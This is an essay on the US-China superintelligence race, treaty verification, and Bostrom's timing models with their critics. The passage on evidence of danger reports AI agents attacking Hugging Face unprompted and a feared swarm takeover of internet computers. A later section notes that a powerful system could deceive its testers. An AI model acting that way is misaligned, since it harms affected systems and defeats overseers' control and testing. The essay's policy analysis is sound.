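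The American government mostly talks about China. President Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). At home, the White House has asked companies to restrain themselves, and on 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

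### A race in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows when racing makes sense. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. The winner of a race gets +10 and the loser gets −10, but each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. A side that builds alone causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and haste raises the risk of catastrophe to *p* plus two percentage points.

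A lone builder gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 100 with probability *p*. Building alone is better than a world where neither side builds only if

10(1 − *p*) > 100*p*

so *p* has to be below 1/11, or about 9.1%. The table gives a side's average result for one risk below that line and one above it.

| What happens | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | +4.5 | −1 |
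| This side holds back and the other builds | −14.5 | −19 |
| Both build | −7 | −12 |

At 5%, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Building brings 4.5 instead of 0 if the other side holds back, and −7 instead of −14.5 if it builds. So both build and end up with −7, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a **prisoner's dilemma**, after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other but would both get shorter sentences if both kept quiet. A promise alone gives little assurance that a side will hold back, because that side would gain by breaking it.

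At 10%, building alone brings −1, so a side that expects the other to hold back will hold back too. But a side that expects the other to build will also build, because −12 is better than −19. This is an **assurance game**, traditionally illustrated by two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will settle for a hare if he suspects the other will leave. Mutual restraint can last in such a game without punishment if each side trusts the other.

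Holding back takes a lot of trust near the threshold. If the risk is 10%, a side should hold back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that the other will too. At 20%, being one-third sure is enough because building is more dangerous. But a side that was certain the other was building would also build unless the risk was above 80%. The race argument can therefore persuade even people who are very afraid of what they are making.

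Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. If one thinks it is 5% and the other thinks it is 10%, the first builds regardless, and the second, expecting this, builds too. Evidence of danger can therefore make an agreement possible, but only if both governments accept the evidence. Amodei points to an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being told to. In September he worried that such a swarm could take control of computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. An event like that would probably raise estimates of the risk in both Beijing and Washington.

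The same numbers can be used to test the worse-rival version. Suppose a careful developer working alone would run a 5% risk and a careless one 10%. If the careful developer stays out, the world faces a 10% risk. If it joins the race and each developer wins half the time, the risk is the average of 5% and 10%, plus two points for haste, or 9.5%, so joining helps slightly. But if haste added three points instead of two, the risk would be 10.5%, and joining would make things worse. Nobody knows how much risk haste adds, so nobody can be sure that the worse-rival argument favours building.

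### What the numbers leave out

Real races have more than two developers, and each makes many decisions over time. A developer that cheats this year may face retaliation next year, which makes cooperation easier. Having more developers makes it harder, because each must trust all the others. The model also allows only building or not building, but a government could slow down, or build narrow systems instead of superintelligence.

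The prizes may also be wrong, because a loser might still get cheap medicines from the winner, and losing would then not be as bad as −10. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of the rivalry to a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first gets something like AGI wins. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes so powerful that none of these matter, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

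Winning could also be worth more than +10 if the winner can stop everyone else. In October 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees about three ways of developing AI safely that the industry had discussed. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Rivals who expect the winner to do that have a strong reason not to let anyone else win.

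Most of the people at risk are missing from the model. Brazilians and Nigerians would suffer in a catastrophe but have no chance of winning. In the two leading countries, the public may value winning less than the government does. If an ordinary American valued winning at only 2 and a catastrophe still at −100, building alone would be a good bet for that person only if the risk were under 2%. At a risk of 5%, a government that valued winning at 10 would want to build and its citizens would want it to stop, even though they agreed about the risk.

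### How far behind China is

The frontier developers are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Borretti observes that no other country is in the race, and that even Europe as a whole is irrelevant. In the January essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, Amodei ranked China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and considered it the country most likely to take the lead.

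China is further behind in chips. Bessent told CNBC in November that it was "probably many years behind". The most advanced American chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. He was defending his government's policy, so he had reason to make the gap sound large.

American export controls explain part of the gap. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the United States restricted China's access to chip-making equipment as early as 2019 and to AI chips from 2022, then tightened the rules each year to 2025. Smuggling has made the controls less effective. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

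It is uncertain whether chip controls will preserve the lead over China. In a policy paper, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and another in which China is close to the frontier. It recommends tighter controls to bring about the first. But Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

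In its paper, Anthropic also urges policymakers to disrupt Chinese efforts to "distill" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. This matters for the futility version because, if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, an American halt would leave them nothing new to copy and slow them somewhat too. It would not stop them, since China has capable researchers of its own.

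With a lead of some months, the United States could therefore slow down for about that long without falling behind. This is a reason to doubt claims that even a brief delay would let China take the lead. But if the United States stopped indefinitely and China did not, China would eventually pull ahead, so a long halt needs Chinese agreement.

### What the talks produced

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington in late September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three-day Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War's red telephone. Neither government made clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

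The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and he signed an executive order making it the official federal term, so the dialogue could cover only chatbots, drones and other AI that is not superintelligent.

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, did not mention a military agreement. It quoted Xi more broadly, saying he wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)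 that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

None of this limits how capable an AI system either country may build, how fast it may build it, or how many chips it may use. Keeping a human in charge of a missile launch would not prevent a company from training a superintelligence. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

The talks may still be useful, because in an assurance game it helps officials to learn that the other side is frightened too. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, advised against expecting a treaty but said the two sides should share their worries about losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate its speed. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, called the long-term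 prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". But private fears are hard to verify, and a government that wanted its rival to slow down would have an incentive to exaggerate them. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Could the two countries agree to stop?

Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why building superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and that neither country wants to destroy itself. This is a good reply if both governments believe the risk of catastrophe is high, but if they believe it is 5%, self-interest would lead them to race.

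Penalties can then help deter cheating when fear alone does not. In the example with a 5% risk, a side that cheats on a mutual halt gains 4.5. A penalty of 10 would remove the temptation even if inspectors had only a 50% chance of catching the cheater, because the average penalty would be 5, more than the gain.

A deal would also need terms China could accept. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. This is a difficulty for Amodei's plan, which calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Controls that keep China behind give the United States something to bargain with, but China has less reason to sign if the United States refuses ever to relax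 them.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed two kinds of treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems whose development takes more than an agreed amount of computation. Governments would negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes a ban on superintelligence itself. The United States would prohibit it at home and then recruit other countries. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it.

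Other drafts go into more detail. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers sample clauses based on earlier arms agreements. Its companion page *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* accepts that some governments might be reckless enough to build anyway, and insists on strict enforcement against them. (The section on violent backlash deals with sabotage between states.)

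### How inspectors would catch a cheat

Monitoring would start with the chips. Miotti notes that Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. If those three companies reported every sale, inspectors would know roughly how many chips existed and who had bought them.

Inspectors would then look for data centres. One big enough to train advanced AI is hard to hide from a satellite. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

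Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can also work out how quickly it could train a model. Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a good chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A site with 100,000 such chips would reach the limit in 29 days, while a secret site with 1,000 would need almost eight years. Anyone who wanted to break the ban quickly would therefore have to hide a great many chips, and inspectors could tell that a small site was unable to do so without reading its code.

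A secret site could do more as algorithms improve. If researchers found a way to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, the site would need only about nine and a half months. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to make monitoring impossible eventually, perhaps within a few years, so he wants a treaty soon. If AI is already speeding up AI research as much as METR found, these improvements may come faster than diplomats usually work.

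The supply chain may not stay narrow either. Smugglers already get chips past American controls, though they might find it harder if the importing country helped to catch them. A Chinese chip industry that no longer depended on TSMC, ASML or Nvidia would be a bigger problem. Commentators in Asia Times argue that export controls encourage such an industry. If they are right, the controls that protect the American lead today could make a future treaty harder to verify.

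Large sites, by contrast, would be easy to find, but it would be hard to know what goes on inside them. The same chips can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model on the same day. Scher concedes that benign AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous work. Inspectors would need to see inside the building or rely on records from the chips, and both governments would worry about spies.

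### Would a ban need a world government?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could put the Statement on Superintelligence into practice without creating something worse. He argued that stopping every country from building superintelligence would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. A statement that spelled this out, he added, would not feel nice to sign. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, endorsed the objection and called the Statement a letter for stopping AI.

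Zvi Mowshowitz answered that Ball and Krishnan had offered only two choices, a world authority or superintelligence as soon as anyone can build it, when there are others. The Statement was meant to establish publicly that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, and working out how to prevent it could come afterwards. He also asked why, if those were the only two choices, anyone would pick the one that probably kills everybody. He pointed out that people who expect superintelligence to be many years away should hardly mind a ban, since it would forbid nothing they expect soon.

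Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters demanded a ban before anyone had settled what counted as a "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to police. He is right about that, and one hidden sweatshop does not endanger the world. Campaigners may reasonably state a goal before they know how to achieve it, but they eventually need a plan.

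Existing treaties suggest that the plan could involve far less than a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in most countries but has no army. It reports violations and governments decide what to do about them, which limits what it can achieve. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. A similar body for AI would not threaten anyone's freedom, but it might not stop a determined government.

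The powers the body needs depend on how much computation superintelligence takes. As long as it takes 100,000 specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. If it ever takes only a thousand ordinary chips, inspectors would have to watch universities, small firms and eventually homes. Ball's objection is therefore fairly weak against a treaty signed now and much stronger against one that must last fifty years. One way to keep the inspectors' powers modest is to solve alignment in the early years, so that the ban can end before enforcing it becomes oppressive.

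The Statement's conditions create a further worry. Ball said he was concerned about the idea of waiting until superintelligence was proven safe, and would have kept quiet about a sentence that simply opposed ever building it, though Mowshowitz doubted that he would have. Somebody has to decide when a system is safe, and whoever decides could favour one country or company. The Toda Peace Institute wants a body that represents more than one coalition, with the United Nations involved, to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. That would reduce the danger of favouritism, but it might let one hostile government block everything.

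A race to build superintelligence could lead to unchecked power, just as a world authority could. If one firm won by disabling its rivals' chips, it would control the world's most powerful technology with no treaty, inspectors or vote to constrain it. OpenAI defends commercial competition partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is true while the competition lasts. People who fear a world authority should fear a decisive winner at least as much, because the authority's members could write limits into its founding treaty, while the losers of a race could not impose any.

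### Banning what nobody can define

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied to Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that no clear test separates superintelligence from today's AI, or research that leads to it from research that does not. He thinks the only effective ban would stop all related research and withdraw the leading systems from sale. He also objects to satellite monitoring, because a large data centre might be streaming films or processing shopping orders.

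Inspectors who tracked advanced AI chips as well as buildings would quickly rule out most innocent data centres, because a film-streaming service does not need 100,000 of the world's most advanced AI chips. They would still have trouble telling a site that runs chatbots from one that trains new models.

Kaplan's point about definitions is more serious, but laws often forbid something measurable in place of the thing people fear. A speed limit allows some dangerous driving and forbids some safe driving, but police can enforce it, and governments adjust it when it works badly. A cap on training computation would be a similar proxy for superintelligence, though with larger faults. Progress in algorithms would keep making the cap too high, and a developer might reach superintelligence through many small training runs that each stayed under it. Lawmakers would need to lower the cap regularly and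 add tests of what systems can do.

The White House says that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence". If a treaty banned super intelligence in that sense, it would ban all AI, including spam filters, so its drafters should at least avoid that term.

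## Benefits to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If a superintelligence could cure these, each day of delay to satisfy the public would lead to preventable deaths. This is probably the strongest moral argument for building superintelligence soon, because the people whose objections the builders would override also stand to benefit.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he called deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His examples were car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, and preventing these does not obviously require superintelligence. By the same reasoning, people who speed up AI would be murderers if their haste caused a catastrophe.

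A rough calculation can compare the deaths that occur during a delay with those the delay might prevent. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence prevented all these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. In the earlier example, where two more years of safety research cut the risk from 10% to 8%, waiting would lose up to 124 million lives and save 160 million on average.

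### The surgery analogy and the 97% figure

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the argument much more carefully. Many readers were surprised that he made it, since his book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to persuade people that AI could destroy humanity. He still thinks it could, but he objects to comparing its development to Russian roulette, because refusing to play Russian roulette keeps a person safe, whereas people will still die if superintelligence is never built. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient who will die of heart disease without an operation but might die during it.

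The paper adopts a **person-affecting view**, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people, in this case those now alive.

In the simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

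(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. People whose death rate stayed at that level would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. So he assumes that medicine could stop people from ageing, but that they would still have fatal accidents.

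The 97% depends heavily on this assumption. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. It would also fall if few people got the treatment. If one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the average would be about 54 years and the limit about 25%.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said it would be misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy would rise at that risk, and he introduces it mainly to rebut people who assume that even a modest risk must lower life expectancy.

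### How long to wait

Few people would launch today if waiting a few years made success much more likely. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. But people keep dying during the wait, so the best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save enough lives to make up for that year's deaths.

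This moment depends on three rates. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

With progress of 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 19%. A risk that starts at 20% takes eight months to fall to that level, while one that starts at 50% takes more than nine years.

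| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

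(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4, a slip that a forum reader caught.)

If research reduces the risk from superintelligent AI very quickly, only a short delay before launch is needed. If research barely reduces the risk, that can also favour an early launch, because people would die waiting for little gain in safety. The longest delays make sense when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

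The model overstates the harm of short delays because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That produces the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With the real death rate and progress of 10% a year, the risk at which it is best to launch drops from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but this correction is large enough to change when the model favors launching.

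### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three complications. One is that people may care less about years in the distant future. If they discount the future at 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year today. Forty years are then worth about 18 of today's years, and 1,400 years only about 33. With no safety progress, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

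Life after superintelligence might also be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the 44% would rise to 72%.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics, but the curve lowers the value of extra years only modestly. Without discounting, a person who followed it would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today if they would otherwise live twice as long, which is probably more risk than most people would take.

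The next table shows the best wait when research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds another.

| Assumption | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
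| Life becomes twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These changes move the best launch date by a few years at most, and launching on that date can still be extremely dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last row, a risk of killing everyone that starts at 50% is still about 21% at launch. Launching then is optimal in the model because any further delay counts as worse.

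### Giving priority to the worst off

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 25-year-old can wait twenty years for a safer launch, but someone with terminal cancer would probably die first. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called **prioritarianism**. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, but he doesn't calculate how much earlier.

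Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If that were right, the young would have the stronger claim, and they would want a later and safer launch. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth having mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Many old people value their remaining time highly even now. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most.

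That is a good answer to the full cup view, but the case for the poor depends on whether the cures would reach them. Many of the world's poorest people die of diseases that doctors can already prevent or treat. A new cure doesn't help them unless somebody pays to deliver it, and Bostrom sets aside most questions about how the gains would be shared.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that safety research proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. They could then examine the system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with the research. Progress would later slow as the easier problems ran out.

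In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% after the first sixteen months, but only to about 8% after the next five years. Under the model, the best choice is therefore a pause of sixteen months.

If developers could have the system now instead of in five years, the best choice under the model would be to take it now and then pause for just as long. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then slow down before releasing it.

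This advice only works if developers can pause once they have a powerful system. Those who hurry to build one may find that their rivals are only months behind and that nobody dares to pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he concedes that current leads are only a few months. A company three months ahead can't take a sixteen-month pause alone. The burst of progress he predicts is also a guess, and if a powerful system could deceive the people testing it, having it available might help them less than he expects.

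Bostrom also models safety tests. He finds that developers do better to base the launch date on test results than to fix it in advance, launching early if the tests go well and late if they go badly. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

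- It might come too early, achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.
- Regulators might produce paperwork that slows useful products without making anything safer.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead dangerously when it ended.
- A temporary ban might become permanent.

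A forum reader replied that most of these worries describe a pause that fails, and that a proper pause would also restrict chips and algorithms. That is a fair answer to the worry about a sudden leap. But governments have to choose among policies they can carry out, and a policy is worse if it often fails. The worry that a pause could become permanent also applies to one that succeeds.

Bostrom thinks that a ban is more likely to become permanent if it results from a popular movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He suggests that a ban could become permanent if the people who decide when to end it are usually neither very old nor very ill, because each group in turn may prefer to wait a little longer. This is a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands public buy-in, but it also shows that the public might have reasons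 to wait that the models leave out.

### Would superintelligence deliver?

Nobody has evidence that people could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom derives the number from the death rates of young adults. The calculation assumes that ageing stops and doesn't show that anything could stop it. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at biology than people are, but it might still need years of trials to learn whether a treatment kept people healthy for decades. Bostrom similarly expects trials and distribution to delay medicines developed by AI just short of superintelligence, yet his models give everyone the full benefit of superintelligence on the day it is launched.

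Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst possible result. A forum reader pointed out that a small group might control an obedient superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. On the other side, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive. Neither he nor his critics can say which correction is larger.

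Comparing superintelligence with 40 more years of life also leaves out the medical progress that will happen anyway. Narrow AI systems like those Drago recommends might find many of the same cures without the same danger. If they raised people's remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the best delay before building superintelligence in Bostrom's model would grow from about 9 years to 24, assuming that every year of life counts equally and that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

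Bostrom accepts that better anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait before launching superintelligence, and he models a case in which death rates fall sharply first. Another forum reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a fall is, although he calculates almost everything else in detail. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow, but that AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives. If so, proponents who want to save lives have a good reason to prioritise medical AI.

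### What people want besides more years

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes the paper for counting how long and how well people live while mostly ignoring what they want. He doesn't think the average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and he expects they would find it absurd to be asked.

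He is guessing, but the surveys described earlier partly support him, since many Americans reject even the futures that AI companies regard as success. Häggström's own example is a little unfair. He says that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour launching immediately at a 95% risk, but they do so only when safety research achieves nothing and people don't discount the future. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which the next section covers.

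People may also care how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could instead stand for the share of people a launch would kill. One forum reader imagined a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. In the simplest model this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, but nearly everybody would call such a launch monstrous. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same. He is probably right, but if so, adding up years of life can't settle the question, as his critics had been saying.

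Other forum readers pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and he thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren might want an earlier one to save their grandparents. No similar preference offsets the wish for humanity to continue. People alive now have that wish, so it could count even under a person-affecting view, but he leaves it out of his models.

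Häggström thinks Bostrom has given himself a "deniability clause", since he can answer any objection by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom answered much that way on the forum, saying that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view and so worth studying by itself. The paper states that its analysis doesn't "on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

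This is a legitimate way to do philosophy, and Bostrom has elsewhere spent years on the interests of future generations. But the paper doesn't always keep to it, as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. A critic predicted that others would use phrases like "swift to harbor" as a vague argument for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. A company that cites the paper as a reason to hurry would be using it to support a claim that Bostrom says it can't show.

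### If future generations count

Surgery risks only the patient's life, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. On a strict person-affecting view, this is no additional loss, because people who never exist can't miss out on anything.

Most people would find this hard to accept. A forum reader asked what politicians would say if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Under the models this would be no loss, yet almost any politician would call it a disaster. Another reader doubted that people care so much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. But people can care more about the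 living and still care a good deal about whether there are future generations.

Even a little concern for later generations makes a large difference to how long people would wait. One forum reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations' sake. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

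People who value future lives as much as present ones would wait much longer. Suppose that humanity could survive for another million years at its present size, with people living for about 80 years. That comes to 100 trillion more lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a trillion of them on average, as many people as would die in 16,000 years at the present rate. (This counts only human descendants and leaves aside the artilects that de Garis valued so highly.)

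It is reasonable to distrust a calculation in which guesses about the distant future outweigh the interests of everyone alive. The person-affecting view avoids this, but it could also lead each generation to accept a 19% risk of extinction to lengthen its own life, and humanity would have only about a one in eight chance of surviving ten such gambles. People are alive today partly because earlier generations either never had the opportunity to take such a gamble or never took it.

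Concern for the future can also be a reason to hurry, because a war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity before superintelligence could help prevent it. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if AI accounts for a large share of it, and to increase it if other dangers matter more.

The best time to launch depends on how large those other dangers are. Suppose the only aim is human survival, superintelligence would end all other threats, and its own risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If the other threats have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If the chance is 1%, the best wait is 8 years, and if it is 3%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

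The lower figure seems closer to the truth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. That leaves a risk of less than 0.1% a year from everything else. These are one careful person's guesses, and powerful AI short of superintelligence could raise the danger from weapons. But the argument for hurrying for the sake of future generations works only if the other threats are many times larger than Ord thought.

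Supporters of building superintelligence have a better argument if a delay might never end. A permanent ban could deprive future people of longer and richer lives, and leave them exposed to dangers that superintelligence might have removed. Anyone who cares much about future generations therefore has reason to want both a long delay and a reliable way to end it.

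## Whether the people put at risk must consent

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. In a hospital, the patient makes that decision. A surgeon who operated on someone who had refused would be committing a crime, even if the odds were good and the operation worked. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once, and nobody has asked most people whether they agree.

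The argument from consent has four premises:

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a serious risk of death or of losing control over their lives.
2. Exposing people to such a risk without their consent wrongs them, unless some special justification holds.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. None of the proposed justifications holds.

If all four are true, anyone who builds superintelligence wrongs most of humanity, even if it turns out well. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the family in his taxi. Häggström's driver asks first, but a driver who jumped without asking would wrong the family even if the taxi landed safely, and the risk to his own life would not excuse him. Likewise,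 the fact that AI developers would also die in a catastrophe they caused does not excuse them.

People who think the danger is negligible can reject the first premise. That is harder for the leading developers. Fortune reported that the head of alignment science at one of them puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were in a better position, because they thought the risk they were taking was far smaller than that. Before the first test in 1945, they calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely and took that chance with everyone's life without asking the public. They were right about the atmosphere, but their written report, dated a year after the test, still called further work on the question "highly desirable".

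Häggström adds that superintelligence would transform work and society even if it went well, and that doing this without democratic consent looks like an injustice. This complaint is weaker, because most important inventions change other people's lives without their permission, as the car did to blacksmiths. The risk of death or of permanently losing control sets superintelligence apart.

### The paralysis problem

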